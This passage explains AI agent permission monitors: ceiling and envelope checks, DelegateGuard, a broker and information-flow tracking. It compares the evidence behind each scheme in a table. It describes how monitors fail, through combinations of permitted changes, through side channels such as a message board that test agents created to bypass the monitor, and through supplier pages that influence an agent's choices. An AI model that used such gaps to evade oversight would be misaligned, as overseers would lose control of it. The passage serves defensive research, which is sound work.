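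Changes that are each permitted can also be dangerous together. A new software library and an edit to a settings file might each be harmless alone but together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this the main unsolved problem in their model. The envelope checks each change against a list, so to catch dangerous combinations the monitor would also have to work out what the agent can do after all the changes. If the agent can run arbitrary programs, the monitor cannot in general work this out exactly, so it has to overestimate what the agent can do and will block some harmless work.

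A monitor also has no effect on a channel that bypasses it, such as the message board that OpenAI's test agents made. DelegateGuard requires every tool call, message, memory write and delegation to pass through the monitor. It also requires network rules that stop agents from opening their own connections.

### Influence without a forbidden action

The true but one-sided note about a rival's late delivery could influence the next order without breaking any permission. The ceiling allows a choice between two approved suppliers whether it is a good one or one that an outsider has influenced.

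Tracking where information came from, as FIDES and CaMeL do, could show that the recommendation depended on a rival's page. The company could then require a second source before a large order. But it can't forbid all influence from suppliers' pages, because comparing them is the research agent's job. Permissions can still limit the damage by capping the order and fixing the payee, but the manager still has to judge whether the choice is a good one.

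### Which schemes have been tested

The evidence for these schemes ranges from a proof without any experiments to tests with live models.

| Scheme | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and envelope | Mathematical proof | No experiments |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Scripted attacks, forged tokens and simulated delegation | No live model |
| DelegateGuard | Scripted tasks and live runs with open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters | No leading commercial models or human approvers |
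| SEAgent, from the smart-lock study | Benchmarks, mostly with single agents | Rules switched off in the multi-agent tasks |
| Kasselman and colleagues' draft | Guidance based on existing standards | No test of the combination |

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision and DelegateGuard took one or two microseconds, far less than a model takes to answer. The greater burdens are likely to be connecting every tool to the monitor, maintaining the permissions and dealing with work that the monitor stops by mistake.

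Nobody has yet measured how well the ceiling and envelope work for an agent that changes over weeks. Zhang and Zhang suggest repeating tasks after controlled changes to an agent's memory, tools, delegates or phase. Researchers would record how often the old grant remained in force, how often the agent exceeded its original limits, how often a harmless change suspended the grant, and how often the user had to approve a new one.
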